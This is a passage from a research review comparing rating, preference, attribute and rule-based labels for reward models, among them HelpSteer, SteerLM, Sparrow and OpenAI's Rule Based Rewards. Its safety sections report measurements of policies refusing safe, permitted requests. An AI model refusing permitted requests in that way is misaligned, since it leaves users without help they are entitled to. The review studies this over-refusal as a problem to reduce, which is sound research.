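Another possible reason is in their guidelines. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only if the responses didn't differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" if only one was correct. The strength of a preference therefore partly indicates which criterion decided it. Weighting by strength makes correctness and instruction-following count for more than clarity and formatting, so the strength-weighted preference is not a purely holistic label.

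### What ratings and preferences add to each other

Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs, which shows that a five-point scale is too coarse to separate many responses. Preference labels, however, don't indicate whether both responses are good or both are poor.

This could explain why training on ratings and then preferences gave the best score, but a second round of training might have helped by itself. To check, Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into preferences and used those in the second round. The score was 92.9%, no better than with ratings alone, so the gain seems to come from new information in the collected preferences. But the gain is small. When they removed 42 prompts whose wording overlapped with RewardBench, the best model's score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%, only 0.3 points above the score for ratings alone.

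Reversing the order gave 92.2%. That score probably reflects mismatched scales rather than a lack of information, since the preference model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4.

The advantage of collecting preferences directly is clearer when the preferences are used to train a policy. With DPO, a policy trained on the collected preferences had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval, a test of simple requests, compared with 32.6% for one trained on preferences converted from ratings. On Arena Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the scores were 52.8% and 47.7%, both lower than the 55.7% the model had scored before this training.

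### Written reasons

The annotators' reasons averaged about four sentences. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two responses, write such a reason and then name the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a model trained to name the better response without writing anything scored 90.0%.

Both did worse than the models that score each response separately, so part of the shortfall comes from comparing two responses in a single pass. The remaining gap suggests that imitating the reasons made the judge less accurate. Wang and colleagues think the model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. The loss function may also contribute, because it covers every word of the reason, so most of the training goes into matching an annotator's phrasing and very little into making the right choice. The reasons were still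 of some use, since training on up to three per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1% to 88.1%.

Later work has had more success by turning the written comments into verdicts or by using them to check a model's own reasoning. Both approaches use HelpSteer3, which contains 40,821 response pairs. Up to three annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about each response.

### From written feedback to yes-or-no verdicts

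*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract yes-or-no verdicts from this feedback. If an annotator wrote that answer A on the seasons is easy to follow but wrongly blames the distance from the Sun, the model would extract "clarity: yes" and "accuracy of information: no". The model had to quote the feedback that supported each verdict. The researchers dropped verdicts of "partially" and kept a principle, such as clarity, only if all the annotators of that response had raised something similar.

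This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million verdicts, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions of the same point. Three volunteers checked a sample of the extracted verdicts, and a majority of them supported 88.9% of the sample.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no for a given prompt, response and principle. Its reward is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Two further variants help separate the sources of the gain. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, mostly tests whether a reward model can recognize correct answers.

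| Training and test setup | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts on helpfulness alone | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, tested on accuracy alone | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, tested on the best fit for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The full method beats preferences by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. But for this result, shown in the last row, the researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of test question, information that the preference model couldn't use. With the principle fixed, the advantage falls to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs. On JudgeBench, training on many principles was better than training on helpfulness alone only when the researchers chose the principle to suit the question. Choosing the principle may be a fair advantage in practice,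 because developers often know whether a task calls for accuracy or clarity.

The gain on RM-Bench comes from the hardest pairs, where accuracy rises from 64.2% to 80.5%. On easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, accuracy falls from 89.2% to 85.5%. One would expect both changes if training on preferences had biased the reward model toward elaborate style and the principles had reduced that bias.

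Matching annotators' principles more strictly leaves fewer but more consistent verdicts, and a middle setting worked best. Training on the 95,000 examples kept by a looser rule gave scores of 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.3% on JudgeBench. Training on the 11,000 kept by a stricter rule gave 81.9% and 73.7%. The full method used 33,000 examples and did better than both.

The yes-or-no approach also did better than preferences as a reward for training Qwen3-32B. Each prompt came with one principle, which the policy never saw, and the reward measured whether the response satisfied it. This training raised the policy's score on a newer version of Arena Hard from 44.0% to 55.6%, while training on the preference model's scores raised it to 47.5%. However, the reward models differed in more than their labels. The preference model gave a score immediately, while the one that judged principles wrote out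 its reasoning before each verdict, which made it about a hundred times slower.

### Rewarding the right reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) used the human critiques in HelpSteer3 to train judges that write critiques before choosing between two responses. Such judges usually learn from a reward for choosing correctly, but with only two options, a judge can often be right for a bad reason. Compared with the human critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and those of one 7-billion-parameter judge were flawed in 44%.

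The Alibaba group therefore added a second reward. Another language model extracts the main points from the human critique and the judge's critique and measures their overlap. The judge earns a bonus only if it picks the right response and the overlap is high enough. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this doesn't require the judge to copy anyone's wording.

The critique bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison, by 0.4 to 3.2 points and by 1.9 on average. It had a larger effect on policies trained with these judges. When four other models compared the answers, the policy whose judge was trained with the bonus won an average of 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. The bonus made each step of judge training take 26% longer.

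Most of the 164,000 preference pairs in that training had no human critique, so another model, trained on HelpSteer3, predicted the bonus for those pairs. In an earlier test, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards. A developer who adds detailed labels to only part of a dataset could run into the same problem.

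### Asking for attribute values with SteerLM

Ratings also let users control a response's attributes, an advantage that a comparison of reward models can't measure. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *SteerLM* that RLHF gives a policy implicit values that users can't adjust at run time. They instead put the attribute values in the prompt. They first train a model on human ratings to predict a response's attributes. They then use this model to rate a large set of existing conversations, and train the policy to reproduce each response given the user's request and the response's ratings.

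Suppose answer A is about the seasons, and the model rates it 2 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. The policy learns to write answer A when the prompt contains those values. A user can later request ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the policy should write a correct answer that is still short and simple. Poor responses are also useful for training because their ratings identify them as poor.

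In *HelpSteer*, raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. Wang and colleagues don't report a similar test for the other three attributes. They did retrain the policy leaving out one attribute at a time, then requested the highest value for all the remaining ones. In the table, higher scores are better for helpfulness and truthfulness, and lower perplexity indicates more coherent text.

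| Attribute left out | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Truthfulness | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 56.1% | 2.88 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5% | 3.07 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 54.7% | 3.01 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 53.8% | 2.97 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 53.7% | 2.87 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2% | 3.72 | 8.3 | 1,022 |

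Leaving out any attribute's ratings worsened the matching measure, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the policy uses each attribute. But the effects were not very specific to the attribute left out, since only complexity and verbosity had a larger effect on their own measure than any other attribute did. Truthfulness fell most without the verbosity ratings, and the helpfulness score fell least without the helpfulness ratings.

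The correlations between ratings may explain some of this. Helpful but incorrect responses are rare in the training data, so a policy has few examples of the effect of correctness alone. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and weakly related to it in HelpSteer, so the training data includes helpful and unhelpful responses of every length.

The SteerLM policy also beat an RLHF policy in 62.9% of human comparisons and used about a fifth of the computation. The two policies learned from different datasets, so this result doesn't show that ratings are better than preferences.

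### Does the policy deliver what the prompt requests?

SteerLM has no step that checks whether a response matches the requested values. Wang and colleagues added one in SteerLM 2.0. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for a request $x$ and attribute values $a$ is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

where $P(a \mid x, y)$ comes from the attribute model and $P(y \mid x)$ from an ordinary fine-tuned policy. Training samples ten responses per prompt and moves the policy toward these ideal proportions. Suppose two sampled responses are equally likely under both the current policy and the ordinary one, but the attribute model gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested values and the second a 20% chance. Their ideal shares are 75% and 25%, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

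Wang and colleagues tested this with only one combination of requested values, chosen to produce good answers. The helpfulness score rose from 8.17 to 8.28, but the Arena Hard score stayed the same. They didn't measure whether the policy followed other requests more closely, although that was the purpose of the change. They also had to request 2 instead of 4 for complexity and verbosity, because responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer. The same requested value can mean something different when the dataset changes.

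SteerLM can also be fragile. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version replaced the trained attribute model with GPT-3.5 and used improvised rules to convert its feedback, so the original method may not have the same problem.

More recent work has moved some of the control from the policy to the model that evaluates responses. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many targets and tests whether a language model can choose between responses according to each one. The reward model in *RLBFF* accepts any principle that a user names. Wang and colleagues tested it on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs they built in which three annotators agreed that one response met a stated principle and the other didn't. The model chose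 the right response in 91.6% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which wasn't given the principle, scored almost as high at 89.5%, presumably because a response that repeats itself or omits something essential is usually worse overall too. A stricter test of control would use pairs in which the response that meets the principle is worse overall.

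## Attribute labels for generated images under a fixed budget

In the HelpSteer2 data, ratings on extra attributes didn't improve the prediction of overall preference. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with generated images, although they had expected attribute labels to help, especially with few training examples. They also took the cost of the labels into account and ran a second experiment to find out why the labels hadn't helped.

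### Predicting attributes first

Their reward model works in two stages. A small neural network takes an image and its prompt, $x$, and predicts $M$ attributes, such as whether the image is distorted or photorealistic. A weighted sum then turns these predictions into an overall score:

$$\hat a_k = f_k(x), \qquad \hat s = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k \hat a_k\Big)$$

Training fits the network to the attribute labels, then fits the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to overall scores. The model therefore needs both kinds of label.

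Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because everything the model uses to score an image has to pass through the attributes. A developer can inspect the attributes and weights to see why an image scored badly. But two images with the same predicted attributes get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one for a quality that isn't on the list. For comparison, Collins and colleagues trained a similar network to predict the overall score directly.

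### The overall label wins

The images came from an earlier study that used DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to produce about 5,000 images from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. Collins and colleagues averaged the nine ratings and used the average to classify each image as good or bad.

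Two AI systems produced the attribute labels. PaLI, a vision-language model, answered yes-or-no questions about eight image qualities. VQ² turned each prompt into questions such as "is the dog green?" and checked them against the image. This produced four more labels, one each for the prompt's objects, their properties, their actions and the relations between them.

Collins and colleagues assumed that every label costs the same. With 1,200 labels, a developer could get an overall verdict on 1,200 images or label all 12 attributes for 100 images. The model trained on overall verdicts made better predictions at every budget shown. It also did better when both models were trained on the same number of images, even though the attribute model had up to 12 extra labels per image.

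None of the models was very accurate. Those that Collins and colleagues plotted had ROC-AUC scores between about 0.54 and 0.70. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good image higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The attribute model did worse than the other model despite having strictly more information, since its second stage also trained on the overall verdicts. The extra labels can't have made the data less informative, so the worse performance must come from forcing every prediction through the attributes. A model that predicted the overall score directly and learned the attributes as a side task might have avoided this problem.

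The labels also differed in quality. Each overall label summarized nine human ratings, while each attribute label was a single automatic judgment. Counting them equally against the budget favored the overall labels.

### What people noticed, and how long it took

Collins and colleagues also tested how well the two reward models select images. They sampled new images from another generator and chose 194 pairs where the models disagreed about which image was better. Three people compared each pair. They preferred the overall-label model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the attribute model's choice in 24.9%, a difference of about four votes out of 582, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. A modest advantage for either model is still possible, since the 95% interval for the overall-label model's share of the decided votes spans at least 45% to 56%.

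In separate tasks, people judged which image had more of each attribute. The last column of the table combines the average time with the share of votes that weren't "unsure".

| Question | Seconds per answer | Unsure | Clear answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 52.7 | 49.5% | 0.6 |
| More distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 0.7 |
| More photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 1.9 |
| Brighter | 18.4 | 43.6% | 1.8 |
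| More visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 1.3 |
| More captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 1.1 |
| More chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 0.6 |
| More disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 0.5 |
| Funnier | 12.8 | 98.6% | 0.1 |

All eight attributes together took 186 seconds, only 3.5 times as long as the overall question, so the assumption that each question takes equally long was clearly wrong. The time saved doesn't change the result, because the attribute model lost even with the same number of images, but the choice of attribute matters a lot. Annotators gave clear answers about photorealism three times as fast as they gave clear overall preferences. Asking which image was funnier took the least time and was almost useless. Brightness was also quick to judge, but a clear answer about it is of little use if people don't care how bright an image is.

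### When the right attributes are known

In the first experiment, nobody knew which attributes had shaped people's ratings. For the second, Collins and colleagues replaced the ratings with an artificial target. A decision tree checked PaLI's labels for whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic, in that order, and declared the image good or bad. They then trained four kinds of reward model on the images alone:

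- one on the tree's verdicts, with no attributes
- one on the three attributes in the tree
- one on those three and the remaining image attributes
- one on the remaining attributes only

Labels for the three correct attributes now worked better than the overall verdict. Adding the other attributes more than doubled the number of labels per image but improved performance only a little. Performance dropped sharply with only the wrong attributes. That model put weight on related attributes, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling", but they were poor substitutes.

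This result shows that the two-stage design can work with the same kind of network and the same image features as before. It also shows that poorly chosen attributes alone can make the design fail, but it does not establish that they caused the failure in the first experiment.

The test was also easy. The attribute labels contained no errors, because the tree computed its output from them. The tree's rule may also have been easy to reproduce with a weighted sum. For example, if "good" means photorealistic, compelling and not chaotic, then weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a cutoff of 1.5 reproduce it exactly. People's reasons for liking an image are probably less tidy. Collins and colleagues also compared the models by number of images, so the three-attribute model had at least three times as many labels as the other model, and its better result doesn't establish that attribute labels are a better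 use of a fixed budget.

### Why the first experiment failed

Collins and colleagues suggest several explanations for the first result. The AI labels may not have matched human judgment, the fixed image and text features may have missed what mattered, a weighted sum may have been too simple, or the list may have left out important attributes. They also allow that attribute labels may have added nothing.

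*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a larger project with a similar design, helps to separate these explanations. People answered 61 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images, such as whether the hands in the image are perfect. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers and combined its predictions in a weighted sum. On HPDv2, a standard test of image preferences, this reward model agreed with people 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, a model trained on overall preferences. A weighted sum therefore loses little accuracy when there are enough good questions. Accuracy also rose as Xu and colleagues added questions, which supports the idea that 12 attributes were too few.

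The AI labels are also a likely cause. When Xu and colleagues tested general-purpose models on similar questions about images, GPT-4o agreed with the human answers only 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the topic. Their own model, trained on human answers, reached 79% to 84%. PaLI is older than GPT-4o, so its labels probably contained many errors.

Both of Collins and colleagues' reward models used the same fixed features, so weak features alone wouldn't explain why one did worse. But the image features came from a model built to score how attractive an image is, which may have made an overall verdict easier to predict than an attribute such as distortion.

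Attribute labels can also reduce the number of overall preferences that a developer needs later. Once Xu and colleagues had trained their model on the attributes, 200 overall preferences were enough to set the weights and reach 77.6% accuracy on HPDv2. With 4,000 preferences, accuracy reached 81.3%, and doubling that number brought no further gain. However, the initial attribute training required about three million answers for the images alone.

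### Buying only some of the attribute labels

A developer could cut this cost by labeling only the most informative attributes of each example. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) tried this with text in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. They used ten attributes, including correctness and readability, and GPT-4o, in place of human annotators, judged which of two responses was better on a given attribute. The reward model again used a weighted sum, but its weights varied with the prompt.

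Their best method chose labels by expected information gain, a measure of how much plausible versions of the model disagree about an answer:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that one version of the model assigns to the first response being better on the attribute, the bar denotes an average over versions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one version gives 90% and another 10%, the gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, because the label would show which version is right. If both give 50%, the gain is zero, and the label may be random no matter who provides it.

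Choosing labels this way improved the attribute predictions faster than choosing at random. Choosing the attributes with the most uncertain predictions did not clearly help. Laguna and colleagues got a reward model that was easier to interpret, but it predicted which response people would prefer overall about equally well under every method.

### Human attribute labels for images and video

Attribute labels seem to help a little when people supply them and the model has no bottleneck. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected judgments of aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality for each of 918,315 image pairs. They trained one model on all four kinds of judgment and compared it with separate models of the same structure, each trained on only one kind.

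| Accuracy on | One model, all four labels | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Aesthetics | 83.9% | 80.5% |
| Match to prompt | 83.9% | 79.7% |
| Detail | 85.2% | 76.8% |

Three extra judgments per pair improved the overall prediction by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the same effort spent on more overall labels would have helped more. The gains on the attributes themselves were much larger, which matters to a developer who wants to control those attributes. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) also found a small benefit. Removing the attributes from its quality model lowered the correlation with human scores by 1.9%.

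Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained a video reward model on labels for three attributes, without any overall labels. It agreed with people's overall preferences in 73.6% of pairs with a clear winner. They didn't compare it with a model trained on overall labels for the same videos, so the result shows that attribute labels can be sufficient, but not that they are more efficient. The same annotators also rated each video, and a reward model trained on their comparisons was more accurate than one trained on their ratings at every dataset size.

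Liu, Liu and colleagues also let users set the attribute weights while the video is being generated, with no retraining. With all the weight on matching the prompt, the guided video beat the unguided one on that attribute 70% of the time. With the weight split between visual quality and motion, it won on those two 86% and 93% of the time but matched the prompt better only 27% of the time, so neglected attributes can suffer badly. These win rates come from the group's own reward model. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) likewise uses separate rewards learned from human comparisons, in its case four.

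The closest match on annotation time comes from labels split by location rather than by attribute. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, generated pairs of five-second videos from partly blurred copies of the same real clip, so that the two shared their motion and differed in detail. Annotators either chose the better clip or compared the clips second by second. Labeling 10,000 pairs by the second took about as long as labeling 30,000 whole clips. An automatic reward model scored the resulting policies:

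| Training labels | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clips | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Every second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Every second, merged by majority vote | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| Every second, half as many labels | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |

Merging the labels into one verdict per clip removed nearly all of the gain, so the gain came from keeping the labels separate, not from more careful annotation. In more than 60% of the pairs, different clips won at different moments, which a single verdict can't record. The gain was modest, though, and with half as many labels the policy did worse than the whole-clip policy on three of the four measures.

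Shorter segments also made AI labels more reliable. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people on 53% of clips when it compared them whole, and on 71% when it compared them one second at a time and Wu, Kag and colleagues took the majority of its answers.

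## Rule-based rewards for safety behavior

In Collins and colleagues' second experiment, attribute labels worked well because the researchers knew which attributes determined the verdict. Safety training can come close to that situation because the developer chooses the criteria and can write them down. For example, a developer may want a chatbot to decline requests for criminal advice briefly and without a lecture. DeepMind trained a chatbot in 2022 on people's judgments of whether it followed such rules, and OpenAI later replaced most of the human judgments with a language model's.

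### Asking people about one rule

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator tried to get the chatbot to break a particular rule, then judged whether it had. They trained a reward model on these judgements to estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule in a conversation. Other annotators picked the best of several replies, and these preferences were used to train a separate reward model. The chatbot's reward was mainly the sum of its preference score and its average rule score, after rescaling.

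Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations to test whether narrow questions help. In half, annotators tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule, and in the other half they looked for anything harmful. Two people then rated each conversation against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.37 on the general rule and 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule. The second figure combines the specific verdicts into one, so both figures measure agreement on an overall judgment.

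They also trained two classifiers on about 380 of these conversations. The first learned from the separate verdicts and took the text of each rule as input, while the second learned only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. The first reached an AUC of 0.85 at predicting whether the chatbot broke any rule in a new conversation, against 0.77 for the second. Trained on half as many conversations, the first still beat the second, with an AUC of 0.81.

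Both classifiers required the same annotation work, because the general classifier's labels came from merging the specific ones. The comparison is therefore good evidence against merging labels that a developer already has. It is weaker evidence about which labels to collect, since a direct overall verdict would have taken less time than a verdict on every rule. The classifiers also differed in design, and the rule-reading one could use what the language model had already learned about topics such as financial advice. The test set had only about 160 conversations.

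Specific rules also directed annotators to problems they would otherwise have missed. When annotators were looking for harm in general, they seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as an example. But the general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of 566 conversations that probed it contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

Training on preferences alone made people like the chatbot's replies much more, but the chatbot also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward and training on adversarial conversations each lowered the violation rate. When people tried to make the final chatbot break a particular rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for several rules, partly to protect annotators from distressing material, and the chatbot remained weak on those rules.

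### From a written policy to a reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that Sparrow required more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Their method, developed at OpenAI, needs far fewer human labels because a language model applies the rules.

The method starts from a behavior policy, which assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, meaning a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. A request to summarize the history of a crime gets a full answer.

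Mu and colleagues then broke the policy into 21 propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader reads the conversation and one proposition and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", which distinguishes a borderline case from a clear one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) suggests that the choice between a probability and a yes-or-no verdict can matter. In two runs that rewarded a Llama model with a safety judge's probability, the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts fell from 10% to 3% and from 14% to 4% during training. When the reward was the judge's yes-or-no verdict, the share fell from 17.1% to 16.5% and from 20% to 12%.

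Next, rules sort the possible combinations of propositions into ranked classes. In a simplified version, when a request calls for a hard refusal, a response is ideal if it declines without judging the user, less good if it declines judgmentally, and unacceptable if it complies. The full system has five classes, with separate ones for illogical replies and disallowed content. Multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling the results gives the probability that a response belongs to each class.

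The final reward adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferences:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response, and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score. The features $\phi_i$ are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and there are 18 to 23 features depending on the response type.

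To fit the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each safety prompt. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct order, so nobody has to rank the responses. For every pair in which $c_a$ should beat $c_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

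which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. With so few weights to fit, a laptop can do this in minutes, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's car. The first response apologizes and declines, the second declines but insults the user's morals, and the third gives instructions. All numbers in this example are illustrative. For the first response, the grader might give a probability of 0.98 that it refuses, 0.05 that it is judgmental and 0.01 that it complies. The ideal class then gets $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$, the less good class $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$ and the unacceptable class 0.01. Dividing these three values by their sum gives the first row of the table. The last two columns show the total reward under two sets of class weights.

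| Response | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable | Helpfulness score | Total with weights 1, 0, −1 | Total with weights 3, 0, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Instructions | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

The helpfulness model gives the instructions the highest score. With the smaller weights, the brief refusal scores highest, but the instructions still score above the judgmental refusal. With the larger weights, the responses are in the correct order and every gap between their scores exceeds 1, so the loss is zero. How large the weights should be therefore depends on how far the helpfulness model scores the wrong response above the right one.

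### Rules against human ratings

For the human-feedback baseline, annotators who already knew the policy rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal response. The roughly 27,000 ratings, covering about 6,750 prompts, are holistic labels, although the annotators had detailed rating instructions. Mu and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and added them to the helpfulness reward model's training data.

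In the rule-based arm, people labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. But the labelers judged each response on many propositions, so they probably made between 7,600 and 10,900 yes-or-no judgments. The saving in human labels is still large, but it is much smaller when counted in judgments rather than responses.

The table compares the resulting policies, each about the size of GPT-4. The first two columns report the judgments of researchers who reviewed responses to 353 prompts without knowing which policy wrote them. The last column reports results on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, as measured by the grader's propositions.

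| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Without disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarize the first two columns with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The score is 97.1 for the policy trained with rules, 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings and 95.8 for the one trained for helpfulness alone. The rule-trained policy scores higher than the policy trained on human ratings only because it refuses fewer safe requests. On the WildChat requests, the rule-trained policy produced disallowed content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on human ratings. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than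 unnecessary refusals could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human ratings.

The difference in over-refusal also depends on the prompts. On 198 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the policy trained on human ratings answered 95.5% and the one trained with rules answered 99.5%. Most of the refusals in the broader evaluation probably came from borderline requests in real conversations.

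### What the ablations separate

Mu and colleagues ran most of their ablations on a smaller policy. Their table of raw results appears to swap the safety and over-refusal headings, so the figures here follow the main text. "Ideal refusals" is the share of requests requiring a hard refusal that the policy refused in exactly the prescribed style.

| Training setup | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Ideal refusals |
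|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human ratings of only 518 responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| Rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules and human ratings | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Rules, no helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Rules, no fine-tuning on ideal responses | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
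| Fine-tuning on ideal responses, no rules | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rules, small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, hand-set weights ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 responses, the policy trained on it almost never used the prescribed refusal style and refused more than a quarter of safe requests. This is their closest comparison of rules and human feedback with equal amounts of human data, though different people did the labeling and each response had one rating instead of many verdicts. When they used all the ratings, human feedback taught refusal style better than the rules did.

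Adding rules to the reward model trained on human ratings reduced refusals of safe requests by 16 points, but it also lowered safety by 3 points and ideal refusals by 10. A developer can therefore combine rules with existing human labels instead of discarding the labels. Adding rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data also improved safety and reduced over-refusal.

Fitting the weights mainly helped balance safety and refusal style against over-refusal. Large hand-set weights produced a safer policy than the fitted ones, but it refused more often. With small hand-set weights, the policy barely learned refusal style, even though it had seen ideal refusals during fine-tuning. Developers could also adjust the result by changing the mix of prompts. A higher share of requests calling for refusal made the policy safer but more prone to over-refusal, while extra prompts about self-harm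 improved the style of soft refusals without worsening the other measures.

Average accuracy on the propositions rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest of four graders to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with the smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with the larger ones, but they refused more safe requests. Errors in how the total reward ranked responses followed the same pattern. With the smallest grader, the total reward put a flawed response above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons on requests that called for a hard refusal, but in 33% on requests that called for an answer. With the largest grader, these rates fell to 0.3% and 1.5%. Teaching a policy when not to refuse apparently takes a better grader than teaching it to refuse.

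### What else differed besides the labels

The human arm's over-refusal may have had little to do with holistic ratings as such. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation, which Mu and colleagues traced to the responses that annotators had chosen to compare. Only a third of the safe prompts came with an unnecessary refusal as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up 1% of its training data, but this was enough to distort the model. The researchers added refusals as bad examples for all the safe prompts and retrained, and the tables show the corrected version. Better coverage in the compared responses might have reduced over-refusal further without any change in label format.

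Rules avoid this problem because the grader judges whatever the model writes during training, so refusing a safe request immediately lowers the reward. A reward model trained on human labels has to generalize from the examples annotators saw. Much of the benefit of rules could therefore come from applying the safety policy directly during reinforcement learning, which a judge giving one overall rating could also do. Mu and colleagues report that grader models were more accurate on individual propositions than when rating responses against the whole policy, but they didn't train a model with such a holistic judge.

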